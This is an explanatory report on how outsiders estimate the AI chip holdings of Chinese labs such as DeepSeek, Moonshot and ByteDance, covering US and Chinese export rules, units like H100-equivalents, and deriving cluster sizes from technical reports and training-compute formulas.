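# Estimating Chinese AI labs' compute holdings from outside evidence

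## The chips, the export rules and the companies

Chinese AI labs publish some of the world's strongest open models, but they rarely say how many AI chips they have. Outsiders try to estimate the number from sources such as research papers, chipmakers' sales, customs data, court cases and satellite images. Published figures for DeepSeek, the best known of these labs, have ranged from 2,048 chips to more than 50,000.

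No public register shows how much computing power each Chinese lab has. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips in question, reports revenue by billing location, and the customer it bills is often a firm that assembles servers and resells them. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public tally of who owns the world's AI chips, puts all mainland Chinese buyers into a single category. Rented computing is even harder to trace. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst at the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Some labs may also have a reason not to disclose what they use. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that DeepSeek could not admit to training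 on certain Nvidia chips without confessing to a breach of US law. ChinaTalk considers its own total for the whole country accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and any one lab's share of that total is even less certain.

### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Most such chips descend from graphics processors, so the industry also calls them GPUs. A server is a single machine that typically holds eight of them. A cluster is a large group of servers joined by a fast network, so that thousands of chips can work on one model together. Chips in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow network leaves them idle.

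Labs use chips for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers over weeks or months, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. A lab with more chips can train a larger model in the same time, try out more ideas and serve more customers. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports what Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026, after the United States tightened its rules. He said that Chinese companies would have less advanced compute to work with and that the training schedule for Tencent's next models would probably suffer. Performance also depends on how efficiently a lab uses its chips. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 largely because its engineers had found ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing.

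The H100-equivalent (H100e), one of three units that recur in this field, lets analysts add up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses their 16-bit speed. The peak speed of Nvidia's H20, for example, is about 0.15 times that of the H100, so 1.5 million H20s equal roughly 224,000 H100e.

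The unit ignores how fast a chip can read from its own memory, which often limits inference. The H20 counts for less than a sixth as much as the H100, but it has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at serving users. The unit also relies on manufacturers' specifications for peak speed, and ChinaTalk regards it as an open question whether chips from Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, reach theirs in practice.

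A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. That is about 58 days of work for 2,000 chips or about six days for 20,000, so the figure alone is not enough to determine the size of the cluster.

A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e for chips smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch AI's analysts thought there was a 5% chance that the true number was below this range and a 5% chance that it was above. They produce such ranges by drawing thousands of random values for each uncertain input and seeing how the results spread, so the interval's reliability depends on their guesses about those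 inputs.

### The export rules

Since 2022 the US government has decided which foreign chips Chinese companies may legally buy, and more recently the Chinese government has set limits of its own. Estimators can use the dates of these rules to work out which chips a lab could have bought openly in a given year.

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's A100, then its leading product, exceeded both, as did the coming H100. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the 2017 V100 and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a substitute. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts. According to CSIS, the company blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to below the threshold,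 left their processing power intact, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the administration had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023.

In October 2023, new thresholds extended the export restrictions to the A800 and H800. Nvidia then made the H20 for China, with much less processing power but the fast memory described above.

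In April 2025, the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, and sales stopped. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports to reduce its reliance on American technology, so a chip now needed both governments' consent to reach a Chinese lab legally.

President Trump said in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. By the end of May it had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped". In July the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so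 far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's US licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200)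 to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Kress also said that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile gives a street price for an eight-chip H200 server that works out to about $37,000 a chip in the autumn of 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 65,000 chips. This rough estimate is consistent with reports that several large companies received about 10,000 each, but it is far below the anonymous figure of 600,000. Nvidia may not yet have booked revenue for most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the anonymous figure may be too high. In either case, an analyst who treated approvals as deliveries would credit ByteDance with up to ten times as many H200s as it is known to have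 received under licence.

Chinese companies had been renting or building capacity in other countries, where they could legally use advanced Nvidia chips. On 15 November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, announced the latest change to the rules, which is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, and for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule took effect on 19 November.

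The table below gives each chip's speed relative to the H100 and its legal status in China. Most of the ratios come from dividing ChinaTalk's totals in H100e by its chip counts.

| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Could a company in China buy it legally? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | Yes, from 2020 to October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 0.32 | Yes, from its launch after the October 2022 rules to October 2023 |
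| Nvidia H100 | 1 | Never |
| Nvidia H800 | 1 | Yes, from its launch after the October 2022 rules to October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | Yes, from 2024 to April 2025; US sales allowed again from July 2025, but China then limited imports |
| Nvidia H200 | about 1 | Only in 2026, with US and Chinese approval; Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November |
| Nvidia B200, B300 | about 2.5 | Never |
| Nvidia GB200, GB300 | about 2.5 per chip, 5 per two-chip module | Never |
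| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | Yes, a Chinese product |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | Yes, a Chinese product |

The GB200 and GB300 are modules that each join two of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to one general-purpose processor, so a report of "1,000 GB200s" can mean 1,000 chips or 2,000. The table omits weaker products that may provide substantial compute in total. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

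### The companies

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade using machine learning. Such funds often run their own data centres. Liang has said that High-Flyer had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022, according to a *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites, it had bought more than 10,000 A100s and spent 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many chips. When Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, the lab could therefore use chips that its parent had bought while the A100 could still be legally sold to China. Few other Chinese AI start-ups had this advantage. The fund and the lab may share machines, which makes DeepSeek's own holdings harder to count.

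ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are far larger businesses that own data centres in China and also lease or build capacity abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is associated with a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which it uses through the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk found that the cluster's size was the biggest unknown in its estimate of Chinese computing overseas. Alibaba runs a major cloud business, develops the Qwen family of models and designs its own AI chips through a subsidiary, T-Head. Its capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60% on the year, as it built more AI infrastructure. Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat and trains its own models. Besides developing models, all three companies use their chips to run advertising, recommendation and search systems and to rent computing to other companies.

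Huawei develops AI models and is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips to other labs. The United States placed it on a trade blacklist in 2019. Its Ascend chips account for most of the AI computing power that Chinese manufacturers have produced, so its output matters to estimates for nearly every other company here.

Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are younger and smaller. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, MiniMax makes text, speech and video models, and Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM series. All three mostly rent their computing from cloud companies. In its tally, Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so a start-up could train a leading model on thousands of chips and be counted as owning almost none.

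## What it means for a lab to have a number of chips

Because labs rent and share chips, a statement such as "the lab has 50,000 GPUs" could refer to at least six different quantities. For the same lab, the largest can be more than twenty times the smallest.

The smallest count is usually the number of chips used in a single training run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to *DeepSeek*, an article from the German technology news site heise. Labs have many more chips than they commit to one run, partly because it is hard to gather them all in one place, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

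The phrase could also mean the chips that the lab owns, but few labs own most of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a tally of chips by owner, lists xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, as the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of its chips. Other labs depend on chips that a parent or sister company bought, as DeepSeek did with High-Flyer's A100s, or on chips they rent, as OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Moonshot do for most of theirs.

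Some counts include chips on order. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had orders for many more H20s, but the United States halted H20 sales that April, and any orders still open would have stalled. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its national total for this reason.

Finally, a count may cover every chip ever bought. ChinaTalk's total does, without subtracting chips that have burnt out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years, so some of the A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021 have probably failed. Others may work but no longer be worth running. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn more from that power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. New chips can also sit idle, because a cluster often takes weeks or months to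 start running after the hardware arrives.

### Owned, used and reachable compute

Three terms cover most of these cases. Owned compute is the chips a company has bought. Used compute is the chips it ran for a given job. Reachable compute is all the chips it can use, including rented ones.

A lab's reachable compute can be far larger than what it owns, as with Moonshot, or far smaller than what its parent owns. Google rents many of its chips to other firms and uses others for its own products, so its lab, Google DeepMind, cannot use a large portion of them. Epoch AI therefore keeps a separate dataset, *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates the computing power available to each developer, whether owned or rented. This measure is close to reachable compute, but the dataset so far covers five American developers and no Chinese ones.

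The terms are harder to apply to a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia. Suppose ByteDance uses 10,000 chips in a data centre in Johor. If Oracle owns them, they are Oracle's owned compute and part of ByteDance's reachable compute. If ByteDance bought them, they are both owned and reachable compute for ByteDance. Existing datasets differ on whether such chips belong in a Chinese total. Epoch AI's ownership data classify chips by the owner's nationality, so in principle they would list purchased chips under China and rented ones under Oracle. Another Epoch AI dataset, described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, sorts chips by the country where they end up, so it would place all 10,000 in Malaysia. ChinaTalk would count them as Chinese in either case, because its national total includes chips that Chinese companies can reach abroad. Those overseas chips make up more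 than a third of its total, so two analysts could agree on every shipment and still publish very different figures for China.

Patel and colleagues report that the fund High-Flyer and the lab DeepSeek share chips at several sites and use them for trading, inference, training and research. High-Flyer may legally own all of the chips, and outsiders cannot see how the two divide them. Crediting all the chips to each would count them twice. It is safer to give one figure for what the group owns and treat it as the most DeepSeek could use without renting.

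Servers pledged to a lender usually remain the borrower's property and stay in use. They count as the borrower's owned and reachable compute unless it defaults and the lender seizes them. A company can also raise money by selling its servers to a finance firm and leasing them back. The finance firm then owns the chips, but the company keeps using them. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, without strict legal criteria, and advises against using its figures for financial analysis. That approach is sensible for estimating what a lab can train, but an analyst who adds up company filings needs to check that the same machines aren't counted twice, as one firm's servers and another firm's collateral.

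### One fleet, three totals

People who agree on which chips to count can still disagree about how much computing those chips provide. According to heise, SemiAnalysis credited DeepSeek with access to 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, as well as 10,000 older A100s. The first three types add up to 50,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, but SemiAnalysis warned that this is not the same as having 50,000 H100s.

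The table converts the 50,000 Hopper chips into H100s in two ways. One uses peak speed, as the H100-equivalent does, and the other uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, according to heise, and the H100 reads 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The table counts the H800 as equal to the H100 on both measures because it differs mainly in its slower links to other chips.

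| Chip | Number | Speed (H100 = 1) | Total by speed | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Total by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 | 1.19 | about 36,000 |
| All | 50,000 | | 24,500 | | about 56,000 |

The same fleet is equivalent to about 24,500 H100s by computing speed and 56,000 by memory bandwidth. The H20s supply 18% of the first total and 64% of the second. If the H20s were all still on order, the fleet would be equivalent to 20,000 H100s on either measure.

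A chip's arithmetic speed is the better guide to its performance in training, and its memory bandwidth is usually the better guide to its performance in serving users, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank IFP. In training, a chip processes a lot of text at once and uses each number it fetches from memory many times, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it can work. When a model answers a user, it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read much of the model from memory again for each token, and it often spends more time reading than calculating.

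An analyst estimating how large a model DeepSeek could train should therefore start from 24,500, and one estimating how many users it could serve should start from 56,000. But training a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 involves having a model generate large amounts of text to learn from, which is similar to serving users. H20s can do much of this work, so 24,500 probably understates what the fleet could contribute to such a model.

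### Objections to the H100-equivalent

The H100-equivalent (H100e) ignores the network between chips as well as memory. It counts an H800 as a full H100, even though the H800's links are slower. Heise reports that DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by assigning part of each chip's processor to moving data. An H100e count includes that part of the chip, although it was unavailable for calculation.

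Number formats cause another distortion. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, unlike its Hopper chips, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which take less work than 8-bit ones but introduce more errors. IFP puts the B300's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed. Since the H100-equivalent uses 8-bit speed, it would undervalue Blackwell chips in a lab that had learned to train with 4-bit numbers. In December 2025, IFP found no evidence that any leading lab was training this way at scale.

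H100-equivalents (H100e) can misstate serving capacity by a factor of ten. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as speed. According to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a trade blog post by Nexithon Technologies, the index rates Nvidia's GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps. The GB300's 8-bit speed is 2.5 times the H100's, so a cluster of 10,000 GB300s would count as 25,000 H100e but do the agentic work of about 250,000 H100s. Part of the gain comes from the network. Nvidia sells nearly the same chip in groups of 72 and in groups of eight, and the index gives each chip in the larger group about 1.9 times the capacity.

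The performance gap between chip generations depends heavily on the task and on whether the analyst compares them per chip or per dollar. IFP found that, per dollar, Blackwell and the H200 are nearly equal for many kinds of serving, but Blackwell is up to five times better at the tasks that suit it best. As newer chips spread, capacity for some tasks is also growing faster than raw computing power. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

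Using peak speed also assumes that chips work as advertised. IFP considers Huawei's chips less reliable than American ones and says their software is prone to faults that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters. A lab that loses days to crashes gets less computing than the rated speed implies, and outsiders have little data on how much less. ChinaTalk says that converting Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, is a main source of uncertainty in its estimate of China's domestic supply.

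Smuggled Nvidia chips have a related weakness, because Nvidia would not service them. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. According to heise, the 10,000 H100s in the fleet above came from the grey market. They are a fifth of the fleet's chips but about 41% of its H100e, so a high failure rate among them would cut the fleet's real capacity much more than their share of the chips suggests.

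ChinaTalk acknowledges that speed "does not give the whole story" but uses the unit because it has no better one. This is reasonable because manufacturers publish a peak speed for nearly every AI chip, and the figure doesn't depend on the lab's software. Measuring real performance would require tests that nobody outside the labs can run on most Chinese clusters. Li's index is a better unit for serving, but its ratios hold only for the kinds of work it models, and it was not built to measure training. Epoch AI still uses H100-equivalents to compare chip owners and users.

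An estimate can avoid most of this problem by giving the number of each type of chip along with the total. A reader who knows that a fleet contains 30,000 H20s can recalculate its value for serving, which isn't possible from a total of "24,500 H100e" alone.

### Bounds and central estimates

Some estimates are lower bounds, meaning that the lab has at least that many chips. One reliable observation can support a lower bound. If DeepSeek's account of V3 is accurate, the lab could use at least 2,048 H800s at the time. Citing 2,048 as DeepSeek's whole stock wrongly treats this lower bound as an upper bound, because the account does not show that DeepSeek owned those chips or that it had no others.

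An upper bound is a claim that the lab has at most a certain number of chips. It needs evidence that covers every place the chips could be or every way they could have arrived. Total sales can sometimes provide this. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Nvidia legally sold about 116,000 H800s to China, so no Chinese lab can have bought more than roughly that number through legal channels. This bound is loose, at more than eleven times the 10,000 H800s attributed to DeepSeek, and it is only as accurate as the sales estimate. No such bound exists for H100s, because Nvidia could never legally sell them to China and there are no published totals for smuggled chips. A data centre's power supply limits how many chips can run there, but not how many the lab has elsewhere.

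A central estimate is a best guess at the true number. Epoch AI uses the median of its simulations, which under its model is equally likely to be too high or too low. A central estimate depends on assumptions about everything the analyst has not observed, so a single piece of news can change it substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 was 240,000 H100e. After news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised the lower end of its assumptions, and the median rose by 30% to 312,000.

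The true number may lie outside a 90% interval, so the ends of the interval are not strict bounds. Comparing two companies' intervals can also mislead. Suppose one company bought 30% of Nvidia's output and another bought 20%, and the output was between 1 million and 2 million chips. The first company has 300,000 to 600,000 chips and the second has 200,000 to 400,000. The ranges overlap, but the first company has more chips in every case because both holdings depend on the same output figure.

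## What the labs' own papers reveal

Many Chinese labs publish a technical report with each new model on how they built it. Some of these reports name the type of chip, and a few give the number of chips or the GPU-hours. The labs know what hardware they used, unlike outside estimators, but they also choose what to leave out.

### Chips named in the papers

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), co-authored by Liang Wenfeng, describes the cluster that High-Flyer built in 2021. The cluster has 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 eight-chip servers, along with nearly 200 storage servers. The paper includes a year of data on hardware failures, so the cluster was still in use not long before the paper appeared in August 2024.

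These A100s are a cheaper version that plugs into ordinary server slots. In the engineers' tests, each ran at about 83% of the speed of the A100s in Nvidia's own servers, and a server built with them cost about 60% as much as Nvidia's. At the usual ratio of 0.32 H100e per A100, the cluster comes to 3,200 H100e, or about 2,700 after adjusting for the slower version.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also states that DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and it breaks down the 2.788 million GPU-hours by stage. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

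The report also gives a cost of $5.576 million, which set off a public dispute over how much DeepSeek had spent. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, and said it excluded earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek also used output from one of its R1-series models to help train V3 to reason, and the table of GPU-hours has no entry for training that model.

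A table of training costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes chip counts given by two other Chinese developers. Baidu, the search company, used 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5. MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks on its M1 model's reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

Moonshot disclosed less about Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) says the company trained the model on H800s in servers of eight, but doesn't give the number of servers or the GPU-hours. It also says Moonshot designed the run to work on any multiple of 32 servers because the resources available for training often change. The cluster therefore had at least 256 chips, and its size may have changed during the run.

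DeepSeek has also become less forthcoming. The V3 report has a section on compute clusters, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has none, and its account of pre-training gives no chip count or GPU-hours. It does report that engineers tested a method for overlapping computation with communication on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. The reported speed-ups were for inference and for the text generation that reinforcement learning requires. DeepSeek therefore had some Ascend chips to test on, but the passage does not show that it trained V4 on them.

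Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 doesn't name the training hardware either. Its footnotes say that Moonshot ran some evaluations on H20s. One test of the model's programming skill used Nvidia Hopper chips and processors from an unnamed "alternative vendor". Evaluations need far fewer chips than training, so these remarks reveal little about the size of Moonshot's fleet.

| Cluster or model | Chips named | Number | GPU-hours |
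|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2 (High-Flyer and DeepSeek) | A100 | 10,000 | Not a single run |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 2,048 | 2.788 million |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | H800 | 2,016 | Not given |
| MiniMax-M1 | H800 | 512, for one stage | About 258,000, for that stage |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | H800 | Not given, at least 256 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4 | None for pre-training | Not given | Not given |

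### From a model's size to a number of chips

When a lab doesn't give a chip count, an analyst can estimate one from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. The standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its internal numbers, also called weights. For each token of text, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

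Only active parameters count in the formula. V3, like most large Chinese models, is a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Converting operations into GPU-hours requires the chip's peak speed and the run's utilisation, the share of that peak it achieves. An H800 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35% utilisation it does about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so V3 would need about 2.6 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

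DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training, about 1% more than the estimate based on 35% utilisation. The close match is limited evidence for the method because it depends on the choice of 35%. DeepSeek's reported hours imply a utilisation of 34.6%, so an analyst who assumes 35% will get nearly the same total.

Other evidence suggests that a utilisation of 35% is reasonable but a little high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a separate set of formulas to estimate that V3 took about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Apertus, an open Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters, all of them active. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took about 6 million H200-hours, according to the table in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Those figures imply a utilisation of about 29%. At that rate, V3 would have taken about 3.1 million hours, or 17% more than DeepSeek reported.

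The number format also affects estimates of GPU-hours. DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. V3's utilisation was about 17% of the 8-bit peak, so an analyst who combined that peak with a utilisation of 35% would get about half the true number of GPU-hours.

The length of the run is usually harder to guess than utilisation. The table shows how many H800s V3's pre-training would have needed under different assumptions.

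| Length of run | 25% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 45% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5,100 | 3,700 | 2,800 |
| 60 days | 2,600 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 90 days | 1,700 | 1,200 | 950 |

An outsider could have estimated from V3's size and training data alone that the cluster had about 950 to 5,100 chips. DeepSeek reported 2,048, well inside that range. The range rules out a cluster of a few hundred chips, but it is too wide to distinguish a modest cluster from one more than twice its size.

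For Kimi K2, the formula gives a much higher estimate than the minimum of 256 chips. The model has 32.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, or 2.4 million H800-hours at 35% utilisation. On 256 chips, the run would have taken 13 months. If it took one to three months, Moonshot used between about 1,100 and 3,400 chips. The true number could be higher, because Moonshot's engineers avoided 8-bit calculation and their training may have run slower than DeepSeek's.

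V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, or three times as many as V3. Training it in 60 days would take about 5,400 H800s. It would take about 7,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs if they achieved the same utilisation, which is doubtful given the reported problems with Huawei's software. DeepSeek has not said which chips it used, so we can't tell from the formula which estimate applies.

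The estimate of 5,400 chips also leaves out repeated and additional work, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. DeepSeek's engineers reported that they never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3 during training. V4 was less stable, and they sometimes had to go back and repeat steps. After pre-training, they trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding and then merged their skills into one model.

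The formula can't give a total when a lab keeps the amount of training data secret. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, but Nvidia's web page for the model lists the size of its text training data as undisclosed. An analyst can calculate only that each trillion tokens would take about 500,000 H800-hours.

### From a paper to a lab's holdings

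An analyst who uses a paper to estimate a lab's holdings assumes that the paper is accurate, that it describes the run the analyst has in mind, and that the lab has at least the chips that run used.

Outsiders can verify only some of a report's claims. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone can confirm how many parameters it has. If the reported number of training tokens is also right, the chips' maximum speed limits how far DeepSeek could have understated its GPU-hours. For example, if it had claimed 500,000 hours for pre-training, its chips would have had to run at 92% of their 8-bit peak for the whole run, which no large training run comes near.

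There is no similar check on the number of chips, since a larger cluster could have used the same GPU-hours in less time. The report describes how the engineers divided the work, with 16 groups of chips each handling a different set of layers and each model part spread across 64 chips. That arrangement needs a multiple of 1,024 chips, which fits the count of 2,048. This makes the count more believable but does not prove it, since 20,480 chips would fit too.

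Even an accurate chip count may cover only part of a model's training. The 258,000 GPU-hours for MiniMax's M1 model are exactly what its 512 chips provide in 21 days, so the figure appears to come from multiplying chips by time. It covers only reinforcement learning. MiniMax had already trained the model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, and the table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists no hardware for that stage. By the formula, this earlier training would have taken about 1.7 million H800-hours, more than six times the disclosed amount. That would have taken four and a half months on 512 chips, so MiniMax probably used a larger cluster.

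If a report is true and covers the right run, its chip count is a lower bound on what the lab could use at the time. An analyst can sometimes add these bounds together. The Fire-Flyer cluster has 10,000 A100s, and V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, so the two counts don't overlap. Both clusters were running in 2024, which means High-Flyer and DeepSeek together could use at least 12,048 chips that year, equivalent to about 5,200 H100s at the usual ratios. This minimum relies only on the group's own papers, and it is almost six times the 2,048 that people often quote as DeepSeek's total. But if DeepSeek disclosed another run on 2,048 H800s, the analyst could not add those, because the lab might have used the same machines for both runs.

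These bounds apply to the compute a lab can use, whether or not the lab owns it. Moonshot, for example, trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg report described by The Next Web. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied that they were H200s but did not deny supplying 20,000 chips.

The figure of 20,000 chips is plausible. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as K2, 20,000 chips as fast as an H200 could have finished pre-training in about 16 days. With as much text as V4-Pro, they would have needed about 34 days. Even a technical report that confirmed every detail would not show that Moonshot owned any of the chips.

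DeepSeek's engineers called the V3 machines "our cluster", which suggests their group owned or at least controlled them. The assumed rent of $2 an hour is only used to price the work and isn't evidence that DeepSeek rented the chips. The group also had a reason to buy, because about two years of renting from a cloud company can cost as much as buying a whole cluster, according to An and colleagues.

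### How often developers disclose their hardware

Most developers reveal much less than DeepSeek did about V3. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (June 2026) examines the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as of early May. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face and a European think tank, believe it is the first systematic audit of the subject.

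For each model, their software searched the Hugging Face description and, if linked, a research paper and a code repository. It looked for terms associated with particular chipmakers, such as "CUDA" for Nvidia's software or the Chinese name for Ascend. A strong match was enough to identify the chipmaker. When the evidence was weaker, a language model made the decision.

The search found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models (about 41%) and no sign of any chip for more than 40%. Many US and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Zhipu was the only notable lab whose documents showed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. News reports have said DeepSeek trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but Ríos and colleagues found no such disclosure in DeepSeek's model descriptions or technical reports. They add that some Chinese developers reveal their hardware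 only in Chinese-language announcements, which the search did not cover.

The audit probably overstates how many developers disclose their training hardware, because "CUDA" often appears in instructions for running a finished model, and a developer can publish those without disclosing anything about training. The published text compares the kinds of chips that US and Chinese developers use but does not give disclosure rates by country, so it cannot show whether Chinese labs are more secretive.

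Ríos and colleagues note that two American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, also don't disclose which chips they used for which model. A Chinese lab's silence about its chips is weak evidence of smuggling on its own, because many developers with no export rules to fear are silent too.

Even a positive result in the audit is of limited use for estimating a lab's holdings, because it identifies a chipmaker and sometimes a type of chip, but not a quantity. Of the six disclosures in the table above, only V3's includes both a chip count and the GPU-hours for a model's entire official training.

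### Why labs disclose or stay silent

A lab can gain a reputation for efficiency by publishing its compute figures. DeepSeek put V3's GPU-hours in the first paragraph of its report and attributed the low cost to good engineering. A good model looks more impressive if it was trained on a small cluster, which can help a lab attract engineers and customers. Labs therefore have a reason to report the narrowest cost they can defend, such as that of the final run alone.

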